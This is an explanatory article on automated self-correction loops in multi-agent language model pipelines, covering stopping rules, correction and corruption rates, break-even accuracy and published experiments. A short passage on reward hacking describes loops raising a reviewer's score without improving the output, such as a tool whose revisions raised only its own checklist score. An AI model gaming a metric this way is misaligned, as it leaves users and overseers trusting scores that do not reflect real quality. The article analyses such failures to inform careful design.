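# Self-correction loops driven by automated metrics in multi-agent language model pipelines

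## How an automated self-correction loop works

A self-correction loop is an automated cycle in which a language model writes an output, a model or program scores and criticises it, and the first model revises it until a stopping rule ends the cycle. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Engineers call such a pipeline multi-agent when each role has its own model call and prompt, even if the same model answers every call. In the fully automated version, nobody reads the output before it is used.

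A company might want a one-page summary of each of its several thousand supplier contracts. One model drafts a summary of a forty-page contract. A second model compares the draft with the contract and rates it from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It gives ratings of 5, 3, 3 and 4, and explains that the draft lists the notice period for termination as 30 days instead of 90 and omits the cap on the supplier's liability. The pipeline requires at least 4 on every scale, so it sends this explanation back to the first model, which corrects the notice period and adds the cap. The new ratings are 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the program files the summary in the database where the purchasing department looks up its obligations. If the contract also renews automatically every January and neither version mentioned it, then the second model missed the omission twice, and the incomplete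 summary has the same passing score as a complete one.

A company can also leave some final decisions to people. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which models detect problematic contract clauses and propose new wording, while domain experts decide on edge cases and high-stakes clauses.

### The procedure

```
inputs: document D, threshold τ, maximum rounds T

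y ← generator(D)                            first draft
best ← y;  best_score ← −∞

for t = 0, 1, ..., T:
    scores, critique ← reviewer(D, y)       one score per dimension
    m ← min(scores)                         the metric
    if m > best_score:  best ← y;  best_score ← m
    if m ≥ τ:           return y            passed
    if t < T:           y ← generator(D, y, critique)

return best                                 never passed
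```

The loop uses the stopping rule that Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied in *LLM-ReSum* to summaries of news articles, scientific papers and patents. It stops when the lowest dimension score reaches τ, or after T rounds. They set τ at 4 on a five-point scale. They set T at 3 because further rewriting can shift the meaning, compress too much or introduce invented content. Using the lowest score makes the rule stricter than using the average. A draft rated 5, 5, 5 and 2 would pass on its average of 4.25, but it fails under this rule because its lowest score is 2.

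Their prompts have the reviewer return its ratings in a fixed, machine-readable format, each with one or two sentences of explanation citing evidence from the summary. The generator then receives the document, its previous summary, the ratings and the explanations, along with an instruction to score at least 4, the pass mark, on every dimension.

Unlike the published algorithm, the pseudocode includes one more scoring step after the last revision. With T = 3, the published version can produce three revisions but scores only the first two, so the third uses a model call but can never be selected.

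Designs also differ in which version they keep. Nguyen and colleagues return the version with the highest minimum score if none passes. The general algorithm in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) returns the latest version, regardless of quality. Keeping the best version protects against a harmful revision if the damage lowers the score. It also guarantees that the final score is never below the first, so a rise over the rounds is weak evidence that the output improved. Kassis (2026) found that the revision loop in *mimeo*, a tool that compiles an expert's public work into a file for AI agents, raised only its own checklist score.

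The procedure can return an output at two points, and a builder should record which one was used for each output. An output returned by the last line failed every scoring, and the only warning of this is lost if the output is stored with the others unmarked.

### Roles, metric and error rates

The *generator* is the model that writes and revises the output. The *reviewer* is the model that criticises the output and usually scores it. A *verifier* is a model or program that only accepts or rejects the output. A reviewer with a score threshold τ also acts as a verifier, because each score either passes or fails. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that scores outputs, usually against a written list of criteria (a rubric).

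The *metric* is the automatically computed number that the loop is designed to raise. In the contract example, it is the lowest of the four ratings. *Ground truth* is whether the output is correct or good, as established by evidence independent of the loop. A lawyer can determine this by comparing the summary with the contract. A *held-out measure* is a measure of quality that the loop never receives and so cannot optimise. The lawyer's verdicts on fifty randomly chosen summaries would be an example, as long as nobody feeds them back into the prompts.

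Four rates describe how such a loop succeeds or fails. Each has its own denominator, and the denominators are easy to confuse.

| Rate | Out of | Share that |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate, c | outputs wrong before a revision | the revision makes right |
| Corruption rate, γ | outputs right before a revision | the revision makes wrong |
| Blind-spot rate, β | wrong outputs | the verifier accepts |
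| False-alarm rate, f | right outputs | the verifier rejects |

Suppose 70 of 100 draft summaries are right, and the verifier accepts a share β = 0.2 of wrong summaries and rejects a share f = 0.1 of right ones. It then accepts 63 right summaries and 6 wrong ones, and sends 7 right and 24 wrong ones back for revision. The parameter c determines how many of the 24 wrong summaries the generator corrects, and γ determines how many of the 7 right ones it makes wrong.

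Papers often report these flows as shares of all outputs, which must be converted to get c and γ. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models answered questions and then revised their own answers. On a set of logic problems, 32.5% of all answers from Mistral Large went from wrong to right and 2.1% from right to wrong. Since 65.4% of the answers started wrong and 34.6% started right, c was 32.5/65.4, about 0.50, and γ was 2.1/34.6, about 0.06.

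### Origins, and three things with one name

The design goes back to two 2023 papers. In Self-Refine, one model writes a first draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, with a separate prompt for each step. Madaan and colleagues wrote the feedback prompt to elicit criticism that is specific (it points to a phrase) and actionable (it proposes a change). In one of their examples, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop. It then criticizes the loop as slow, proposes the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2 and revises the program to use it. Each revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback, and the cycle ends after at most four rounds.

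*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The evaluator returns only a score. The self-reflection model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson, and the actor retries the task with the last few lessons in its prompt. This repeats until the evaluator accepts the result. The loop works very differently depending on whether the evaluator is a language model, a hand-written rule, a set of program tests or a comparison with the correct answer.

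What people call self-correction covers three arrangements, which differ in the information that reaches the revision.

*Intrinsic self-correction* means that a model rereads and revises its own answer without any new information. Self-Refine works this way, as does *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models on long pieces of writing. In RAVEL, the model rates its own sections from 1 to 10, marks any section below 8 for revision, and chooses when to finish, within a limit of 50 steps. People build such systems in the hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. For some tasks it clearly is. In the logic problems of Stav and colleagues, for example, finding values that make a long formula true is hard, but checking a proposed set of values is simple.

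In *cross-model review*, a second model writes the criticism. This model may notice things the generator missed, but it doesn't test the answer against the world. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tests a minimal version. One model solves a problem, and the reviewer sees the problem and the solution but never the ground truth. The reviewer either accepts the solution or rejects it with a written critique, in which case the first model revises once. The experiment counts empty or unreadable reviews as acceptances, and the paper reports how often they occur. In an unattended pipeline, the same default would let a broken reviewer pass everything.

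Some designs fall between these two. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) has a model review an output in a fresh session that contains only the output and a standard review prompt. This requires no second model, and the session leaves out the instructions and reasoning behind the output, which might incline a model to endorse it.

*Revision against an outside check* uses a result that does not depend on a model's opinion, such as the output of a test suite, a compiler or a search in a trusted source. A model may still write the criticism. In *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that builds test material for question-answering systems, a language model criticises each product against a rubric, but a deterministic validator (a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input) decides whether it passes. The loop ends when the product passes or the maximum number of rounds is reached. The check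 catches only the errors its rule covers. A program that looks up every figure of a contract summary in the contract would catch an invented number, but it would accept a 30-day payment term misreported as the notice period and would not detect that a renewal clause was missing. Tests that a model wrote for its own program, which Shinn and colleagues also used, have a similar limit because running them yields new information only about what the model chose to test.

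The distinction matters because results from one arrangement do not carry over to another. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and concluded that reliable external feedback helps models correct their mistakes, while feedback from prompted models alone mostly does not. The survey set aside experiments that fed ground truth into the loop, classing them as unrealistic because a pipeline in real use has no answer key. In one Reflexion experiment, for example, the system compared each answer with the correct one between attempts and retried only the failures.

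### Revising the prompt instead of the output

A loop can also revise the prompt that produces many outputs, which Kamoi and colleagues list as prompt optimisation. In the contract example, a reviewer would score summaries of perhaps fifty contracts. A model would then look for recurring faults and add an instruction to the prompt, such as "state how the contract renews". The loop would keep the new prompt if the average score rose.

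A bad revision of the prompt affects every summary written afterwards, while a bad revision of one summary misleads only those who consult that contract. The prompt can also become too closely fitted to the fifty agreements, so the builder needs to judge it on contracts the loop never used. But a finished prompt is only about a page long, so a person can read it once and test it before thousands of outputs depend on it. A loop that rewrites each output separately has no single point at which a person could do this.

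### From research design to common practice

Developers' manuals had a name for the design by December 2024. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommends it when the evaluation criteria are clear, feedback demonstrably improves a model's responses, and the model can give useful feedback itself. AWS's *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops* also lists "expensive or unavailable" human review among the favourable conditions, and it allows different models in the two roles.

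Anthropic now offers the loop as a ready-made feature. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a rubric and the platform supplies a grader with its own context window, separate from the working model's. The grader explains which criteria passed or failed, and the explanation goes into the next round. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) build an example in which one model drafts a research brief with citations and the grader opens every link and checks every quotation, so the model's review includes a check against outside sources.

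A pipeline can be configured to run with or without a human reader. *SciDER* (2026), a system that automates data-based research, shows the critic's findings to a domain expert when it runs interactively. When it runs unattended, another model call verifies the critic's claims in the expert's place, and the loop allows at most two retries by default.

Software offers the easiest estimate of how common such loops are. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This figure does not measure how many use unattended loops, because 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging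 it. That review may be superficial, though, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review.

For code, defects that reach production are among the few sources of ground truth available without commissioning a study, but only 22% of respondents said their organisations track them.

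### What a passing score leaves open

Reward hacking means raising a metric without improving what its designer meant it to measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what it stands for once people or programs optimise it.

A self-correction loop is designed to optimise a measure. The company with the contracts has a score for every summary but no ground truth to check the scores against. It cannot work out its reviewer's blind-spot rate from the scores, because the summary without the renewal clause and a complete one both scored 4. The central question about these loops is therefore what anyone can infer about an output from its score if nobody reads it.

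## When another round of revision raises accuracy

Whether a round of revision raises accuracy depends on the starting accuracy, the correction rate c and the corruption rate γ.

### The break-even condition

Let p₀ be the share of outputs that are right before a round, and p₁ the share that are right after it. The right outputs after the round are of two kinds: those that were right and stayed right, p₀(1 − γ), and those that were wrong until the revision repaired them, (1 − p₀)c. Adding these and subtracting p₀ gives the change in accuracy:

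```
p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ
```

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an accounting identity, not a theory about models. It holds exactly for any set of outputs, as long as the same yes-or-no rule decides what counts as right before and after revision. The rule could be agreement with an answer key, a set of program tests or a lawyer's verdict on a contract summary.

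Accuracy rises if the first term is larger than the second, which means that

```
c > γ · p₀ / (1 − p₀)
```

The fraction p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. It is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95, so the condition becomes much harder to meet as the first drafts improve.

A loop with c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05 repairs 30% of wrong outputs and breaks 5% of right ones in each round. If 750 of 1,000 first drafts are right, one round repairs 75 and breaks about 37, raising accuracy from 0.75 to 0.7875. If 950 are right, the same round repairs 15 and breaks about 47, lowering accuracy from 0.95 to 0.9175. When accuracy starts at 0.95, any corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, causes a net loss even if the revision repairs every wrong output.

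Solving the condition for p₀ gives a break-even accuracy of c/(c + γ), which is 0.857 for this loop. A round of revision raises accuracy if the drafts start below that level and lowers it if they start above it.

The condition gives equal weight to repairing a wrong output and breaking a right one, which may not suit a company whose staff rely on the summaries that were right. If a breakage matters λ times as much as a repair, the builder should multiply γ by λ. With λ = 2 and a starting accuracy of 0.75, the example loop only breaks even.

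### How the reviewer sets the rates

In a loop with a reviewer, only the outputs it flags go back for revision. Suppose it flags a share r of the wrong outputs, so that r is 1 minus the blind-spot rate β, and a share f of the right ones. The revision then repairs a flagged wrong output with chance h and breaks a flagged right output with chance b. This gives c = rh and γ = fb, and the break-even condition becomes

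```
(r / f) · (h / b) > p₀ / (1 − p₀)
```

The ratio r/f measures how much more likely the reviewer is to flag a wrong output than a right one. The ratio h/b measures how much more likely the generator is to repair a flagged output than to break it.

The verifier in the previous section had r = 0.8 and f = 0.1. When 70 of 100 summaries were right, it sent back 24 wrong ones and 7 right ones. If h is 0.5 and b is 0.3, the generator repairs 12 and breaks about 2, and accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80. When 95 of 100 are right, the same verifier sends back 4 wrong ones and between 9 and 10 right ones, so most of the summaries it flags are right even though it makes few mistakes. The generator repairs 2 and breaks almost 3, and accuracy falls slightly, from 0.95 to 0.94.

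Real reviewers differ widely in r/f, and the one that catches more errors is not always better for a loop. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models check their own answers to questions in mathematics, science and common sense. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters flagged 77% of its wrong answers but also 57% of its right ones, giving an r/f of 1.4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 42% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, giving an r/f of 4.7. With h and b as above, the small model's flags would raise accuracy only if it started below 0.69, while the large model's would raise it from any starting point below 0.89.

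A builder needs to measure the reviewer and the generator separately, because finding an error does not fix it. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that how well models detected their errors did not predict how well they corrected them. A builder can also try to lower γ by adding an instruction to change only the passage that the critique names, which may reduce b. An outside check that never rejects a correct output also lowers γ, because it makes f zero, and a round then cannot lower accuracy.

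### Repeated rounds

If c and γ stay the same and every output goes through every round, the accuracy after each round follows from the accuracy before it:

```
p(t+1) = c + (1 − c − γ) · p(t)
p(t)   = p* − (1 − c − γ)^t · (p* − p₀),     where p* = c / (c + γ)
```

Accuracy moves towards the limit p*, which equals the break-even accuracy. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − c − γ. With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, this factor is 0.65, so three rounds close about 73% of the initial gap.

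| Rounds of revision | Starting at 0.75 | Starting at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.868 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks. They asked each model the same question again for five rounds, showing it only its latest answer. The curve they calculated from a single round closely matched the accuracy they measured over all five. They also set the starting accuracy of one model, Llama3-8B, at levels from 0% to 100% by choosing which first answers to give it. The model ended at the same accuracy each time.

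Under these assumptions, if a loop loses accuracy in its first round, more rounds cannot restore it, because they move accuracy further towards the same limit. The exception is a loop with γ = 0, whose limit is 1 for any c above zero. Yang and colleagues reproduced that case by stopping revision as soon as an answer was right, which requires an answer key.

### Paired experiments

To find c and γ, an experimenter has to check the same outputs before and after a revision. Reitich did this for two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model first solved the problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in its prompt. The experiment isolates how reading another model's work affects a model's answers, because each model read the other's solution without having to criticise it.

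Mistral's solutions cut Llama's accuracy from 0.838 to 0.674. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. It had so many right answers to lose that even correcting all 81 wrong ones would not have made up for the losses, since c would have had to exceed 1.4. Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 0.346 to 0.852, with Mistral correcting 263 of its 327 wrong answers and losing 10 of its 173 right ones.

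The second result is less impressive given that Llama alone scored 0.838 on the same problems, with only seven fewer correct answers than Mistral had with Llama's help. Someone with both models could have got nearly all of the gain by giving the problems to Llama and skipping the second call.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the same transitions for models revising their own answers without outside information. The table shows three of those results and Reitich's two, with the break-even accuracy calculated from each pair of rates. GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

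| Setting | Accuracy before | c | γ | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solutions (Reitich) | 0.838 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.674 |
| Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solutions (Reitich) | 0.346 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 0.174 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.430 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 0.893 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.882 |
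| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 0.858 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.876 |

The two Llama-3.1 models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the larger one's fell by 1.1. This happened because the smaller model started with lower accuracy, so it had more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its errors than either Llama model, but its accuracy still rose from a high starting point because it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

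Material added to the revision prompt can also change the rates. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 Python programs that it had written and that passed their tests. After revision, 28 of them failed, compared with 100 when the prompt also contained a helper text written by Mistral. Because the experiment included only working programs, it measures γ (0.08 without the helper and 0.28 with it) but not whether the helper would have repaired more of the broken ones. Llama had written 960 programs, and 603 of them failed their tests. The helper would have to repair more than 100 of those 603, a correction rate of about 0.17, to be worth including.

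The order of the candidate answers also matters. In another of Reitich's tests, a judge model chose among four candidate answers to each problem, with the original answer listed first. Shuffling the candidates raised the estimate of c from 0.26 to 0.35, but it also raised the estimate of γ from 0.02 to 0.08. Before the shuffling, the judge had often kept the original answer just because it came first, which protected answers that were already right.

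Accuracy scores from before and after a revision don't show how many answers the model repaired and how many it broke. Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that GPT-4, a model now several generations old, went from 191 right answers to 183 on 200 GSM8K problems after reviewing its own work. In Reitich's reanalysis, the model broke at least 8 right answers and at most 17, because it had only nine wrong answers to repair. Its correction rate, the share of wrong answers it repaired, could have been anything from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the model revised only the answers that the answer key marked as wrong, and the score rose to 195. No right answer could change in that version, so the model repaired exactly four of the nine.

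### Which models gain from revising their own answers

Newer models do not reliably gain from rereading their own work either. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested repeated self-revision on GSM8K, the harder mathematics benchmark MATH, and StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 and four others lost accuracy. (That makes eight models, although the abstract counts seven.)

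The three models that did not lose accuracy all had corruption rates below 0.5%, a threshold that Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction. This boundary is unlikely to be general, because Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points in Zhang's data with a corruption rate of 19%. The break-even condition would produce a boundary as low as 0.5% for models that already solve most of a benchmark. At an accuracy of 0.95, for example, a corruption rate of 0.5% cancels a correction rate of 9.5%.

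Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer first. This cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. A 2% corruption rate can lower accuracy by at most 2 points per round, so if the rate was steady, the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds. The new prompt barely affected models whose corruption rates were already very low.

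The prompt stopped revision from lowering accuracy, but a gain of 0.2 points hardly justifies the extra calls. Liu and Meng conclude that prompting can keep a model from making its answers worse, but that a real gain requires a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training. This fits the earlier survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found that large-scale fine-tuning could enable self-correction where prompting alone generally had not.

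Zhang's results cover more models, 29 in all, but only open-weight ones. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. For 11 of the models, Zhang also compared five revision instructions on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it the least. With instructions that put more pressure on the model to change its answer, more right answers became wrong than wrong answers became right. A critic prompt that requires the model to find a fault could plausibly have the same effect.

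### Whether the rates stay constant

The formula for repeated rounds relies on c and γ staying constant. Yang and colleagues found that both were nearly constant from round to round for Llama3-8B, but results from other experiments differ. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models up to five rounds to revise answers to two sets of questions. When the models wrote free-form answers, accuracy rose quickly in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as they replaced more right answers with wrong ones. When they chose from a list of options, few answers changed in either direction.

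If c and γ are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy can approach its limit from below or above, but it cannot rise and then fall. At least one rate must therefore have changed where free-form accuracy declined after its early gains. The prompts may explain why the two studies differ. Rahmani and colleagues kept all earlier answers in the conversation, while Yang and colleagues showed the model only the latest one. Self-Refine also puts every earlier draft in the prompt, so it is closer to the setup used by Rahmani and colleagues, in which accuracy declined.

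The correction rate can also fall because early rounds repair the easy errors. Suppose that half of the wrong outputs have a 60% chance of repair and the other half have no chance. The first round repairs 30 of every 100 wrong outputs. Of the 70 left, only 20 are repairable, so the second round repairs 12 and the correction rate drops from 0.30 to 0.17, although the model works as before. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) offers some evidence that tasks differ in this way. It studied models repairing their own programs with feedback from running them, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

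Unlike these experiments, a typical production loop releases each output as soon as it passes. Later rounds involve only the rejected outputs, so the break-even condition applies to the accuracy of that group.

A second round can turn a loop's net loss in accuracy into a gain. Suppose the verifier from before, with r = 0.8, f = 0.1, h = 0.5 and b = 0.3, checks 1,000 drafts, of which 950 are right. It sends back 95 right drafts and 40 wrong ones, and the revision lowers overall accuracy from 0.95 to 0.94. The 135 revised outputs are still in the loop, but only about 86 of them (64%) are now right. If the rates hold, the second round repairs about 19 and breaks fewer than 3, which raises overall accuracy to 0.96, above where it started.

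These rates probably won't stay constant from round to round. Samanta and colleagues measured how well models judged the answers that remained in the loop at each round. The share of wrong answers that the models flagged rose, but the share of right answers that they recognised fell sharply. Selection must be part of the reason, since many of the right answers still in the loop are there because the same model has already rejected them once. In the example above, if nothing else changed, the second round would still raise accuracy unless f rose from 0.1 to about 0.75. If h also fell, a much smaller rise in f would cancel the gain.

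Over whole runs of Samanta and colleagues' method, the models corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at the start and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. Samanta and colleagues describe this as fixing more than it breaks, but because the first percentage is a share of wrong answers and the second a share of right ones, the models correct more answers than they spoil only when starting accuracy is below 0.73.

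### Why stronger generators leave less room for gain

A better generator produces fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to spoil, so another round is less likely to raise accuracy. Even a perfect reviser can add no more than 1 − p₀. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. Li found that on mathematics problems the most accurate model tested, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while a weaker one corrected 26.8%. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. At that correction rate, the strong model could gain at most 1 point from a round, and it would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than about 1.1% of its right answers.

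Models that reason at length before answering may already do much of what a revision would do. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason Gemini Pro improved only modestly on difficult questions where weaker models improved more. The benchmark study *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* likewise found that extra self-correction helped reasoning models little and took a lot of time.

A strong model can still benefit from a loop, because p₀ is the accuracy on a particular task. A model that answers nearly every school arithmetic problem correctly may still get half of its contract summaries wrong, if a summary counts as right only when it includes every obligation. Revision could then correct many of them, provided the reviewer can tell which summaries are incomplete.

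### Estimating the rates before deployment

A builder can estimate c and γ by running the loop on a sample of real inputs and saving each output before and after revision. Someone then has to establish whether each version is right, by the same rule and without using the loop's own score. Suppose a company does this for 200 contract summaries:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
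| Right before revision | 142 | 8 |
| Wrong before revision | 15 | 35 |

The correction rate is 15/50, or 0.30, and the corruption rate is 8/150, or 0.053. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.785. But only 23 summaries changed status, and if corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about one time in five. The company should check more summaries before it relies on the gain. With 1,000 summaries and the same rates, the gain would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

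The estimates are harder to obtain when accuracy is high. If 190 of the 200 first drafts are right, the correction rate rests on ten outputs, and three repairs out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 0.07 to 0.65. If c is 0.30, the loop lowers accuracy when the breakage rate γ is above 1.6%. Even a pilot that broke none of the 190 correct drafts would only just rule that out. A company with very accurate drafts may need to check thousands of outputs to show that a revision step helps, which is a reason to doubt that the step is worth running.

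To learn which part of the loop to improve, the builder should also record the reviewer's verdict on each draft. The builder can then calculate r, f, h and b separately, but only if the sample includes drafts that the reviewer accepted. Later rounds need their own counts, for the reasons given above.

The sample must also resemble the work the loop will do. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong on logic problems, but up to 13.25% on two collections of very hard questions. Reitich tested the effect of a changing mix by estimating rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. When the mix stayed the same, one pair of rates for all levels predicted the final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. The average error was 7.1 points when the new problems all came from a single level, and using separate rates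 for each level reduced it to about 3.8 points. For contracts, this suggests separate estimates for short standard agreements and long negotiated ones, if there are enough of each.

A run's accuracy figures can look valid even when many answers were kept by default or cut short, so a log should record defaults, cut-off outputs and unreadable answers alongside the results. Zhang found that one model, OLMo-3-7B, had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and that no answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The program kept the old answer unless the model clearly asked for a change, and 432 of the 1,319 answers stayed in place through that default. In another run, about half of the first answers and two fifths of the revisions came from reasoning that hit a length limit before it was finished.

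Once the rates are known, the simplest choice is to revise everything or nothing. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, rates from two samples of problems correctly predicted that Mistral's solutions would lower Llama's accuracy on a third, and leaving them out avoided an average loss of 20 points. A builder can also try to revise only the outputs likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to pick these outputs from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively lost the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because it is unclear from the surviving records whether the test data were always separate from the data used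 to tune the classifiers. A builder who adds such a classifier should compare it on fresh examples with revising everything and revising nothing.

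## Whether loops improve outputs in practice

Published gains from self-correction loops are hard to compare because the studies measured them differently. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) report in *CAF-Gen* that their loop raised the share of outputs its reviewer accepted by 57 percentage points. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *AMTFV* a 9-point rise in the share of competition mathematics problems solved correctly. The smaller gain is stronger evidence because the mathematics study checked final answers against an answer key that the loop did not have access to, while the CAF-Gen figure counts acceptances by the same reviewer whose criticisms guided the revisions.

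A 9-point rise in accuracy on 1,000 problems means 90 more right answers, but a 57-point rise in acceptance on 1,000 outputs means only that the reviewer accepts 570 more of them. How many of those are right remains unknown, and would remain so even if acceptance rose by 80 points. Readers should therefore ask whether the measure was independent of the loop before asking how large the gain was. The exception is a program that tests for exactly what the builder wants, which can both guide the revisions and grade the result.

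### Loops steered by an exact check

Loops that run without a human reader have their best record on tasks where a program can test each output exactly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses such a loop to search for better algorithms. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring program. Language models propose changes to the code, and the scoring program runs each new version and returns a number, such as how many multiplications it needs. A database keeps the promising versions, and later prompts include some of these with their scores so the models can build on them.

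AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can confirm this by expanding the formulas. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), from Sakana AI, follows the same design but aims to find good programs with far fewer trials.

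A system that scores each proposed change to a program and keeps the best version can work even when very few proposals are improvements. If 999 of 1,000 proposals make the program worse, the scoring program rejects them, and only computing time is lost. A person still has to write the scoring program, and one that timed the candidates without checking their results would score a fast program highly even if its answers were wrong.

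Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games had such a check long before they had capable models. They compile the rebuilt code and compare its machine instructions with the original game's, and a function is finished when the two are identical. By October 2026, AI was doing work that used to take volunteer teams years, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026). *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) attributes this success to the automatic comparison. A match proves that the rebuilt function behaves like the original, but not that anyone can read the code, because the finished game contains no trace of the programmers' comments for the comparison to use.

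### Mathematics loops graded against an answer key

Most tasks lack a complete check, so a model has to decide what to test. In AMTFV, the model sets up the test and mathematical software carries out the computation. One of the examples from Zou and colleagues concerns a chocolate bar that costs *c* and a vanilla bar that costs *c* + 2. One person buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, another buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8*c* + 6. The model asks the software to simplify the difference between the true total and the proposed one:

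```
c + 3(c + 2) + 5c − (8c + 6) = c
```

A right answer would leave zero, so the model rejects this one and revises it. If the revision doesn't change the rejected answer, the model rewrites the test instead. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

The software makes no arithmetic errors, but it computes only what the model requests. In one competition problem, the goal was to find the smallest value that meets certain conditions. The first answer, 155, met some of them. Two earlier methods kept that answer, while AMTFV used the software to search for smaller values and reached the correct answer, 110.

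The experiment used 170 difficult problems and seven model settings from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families, which makes 1,190 answers. At the start, 543 were right and 647 were wrong. AMTFV corrected 119 of the wrong answers (18.4%) and changed 15 of the right ones to wrong (2.8%).

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a forward test to the kind of backward test used in AMTFV. The backward test checks the proposed answer against the conditions of the problem. The forward test lists the solution's main claims in order and checks whether each follows from the problem and the claims before it. The loop accepts an answer only if the same version passes both tests, so a solution that changes must pass both again.

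The table compares these loops with two others that started from the same 1,190 answers. In ProgCo, the model writes a program to check its answer, and ProgCo-Py adds feedback from running Python code. The rates cover whole runs, not single rounds.

| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | – | 45.6% |
| ProgCo | 9.4% | 3.7% | 49.1% |
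| ProgCo-Py | 12.2% | 4.2% | 50.3% |
| AMTFV | 18.4% | 2.8% | 54.4% |
| Forward test only | 32.5% | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| BiVerify | 40.3% | 4.1% | 65.7% |

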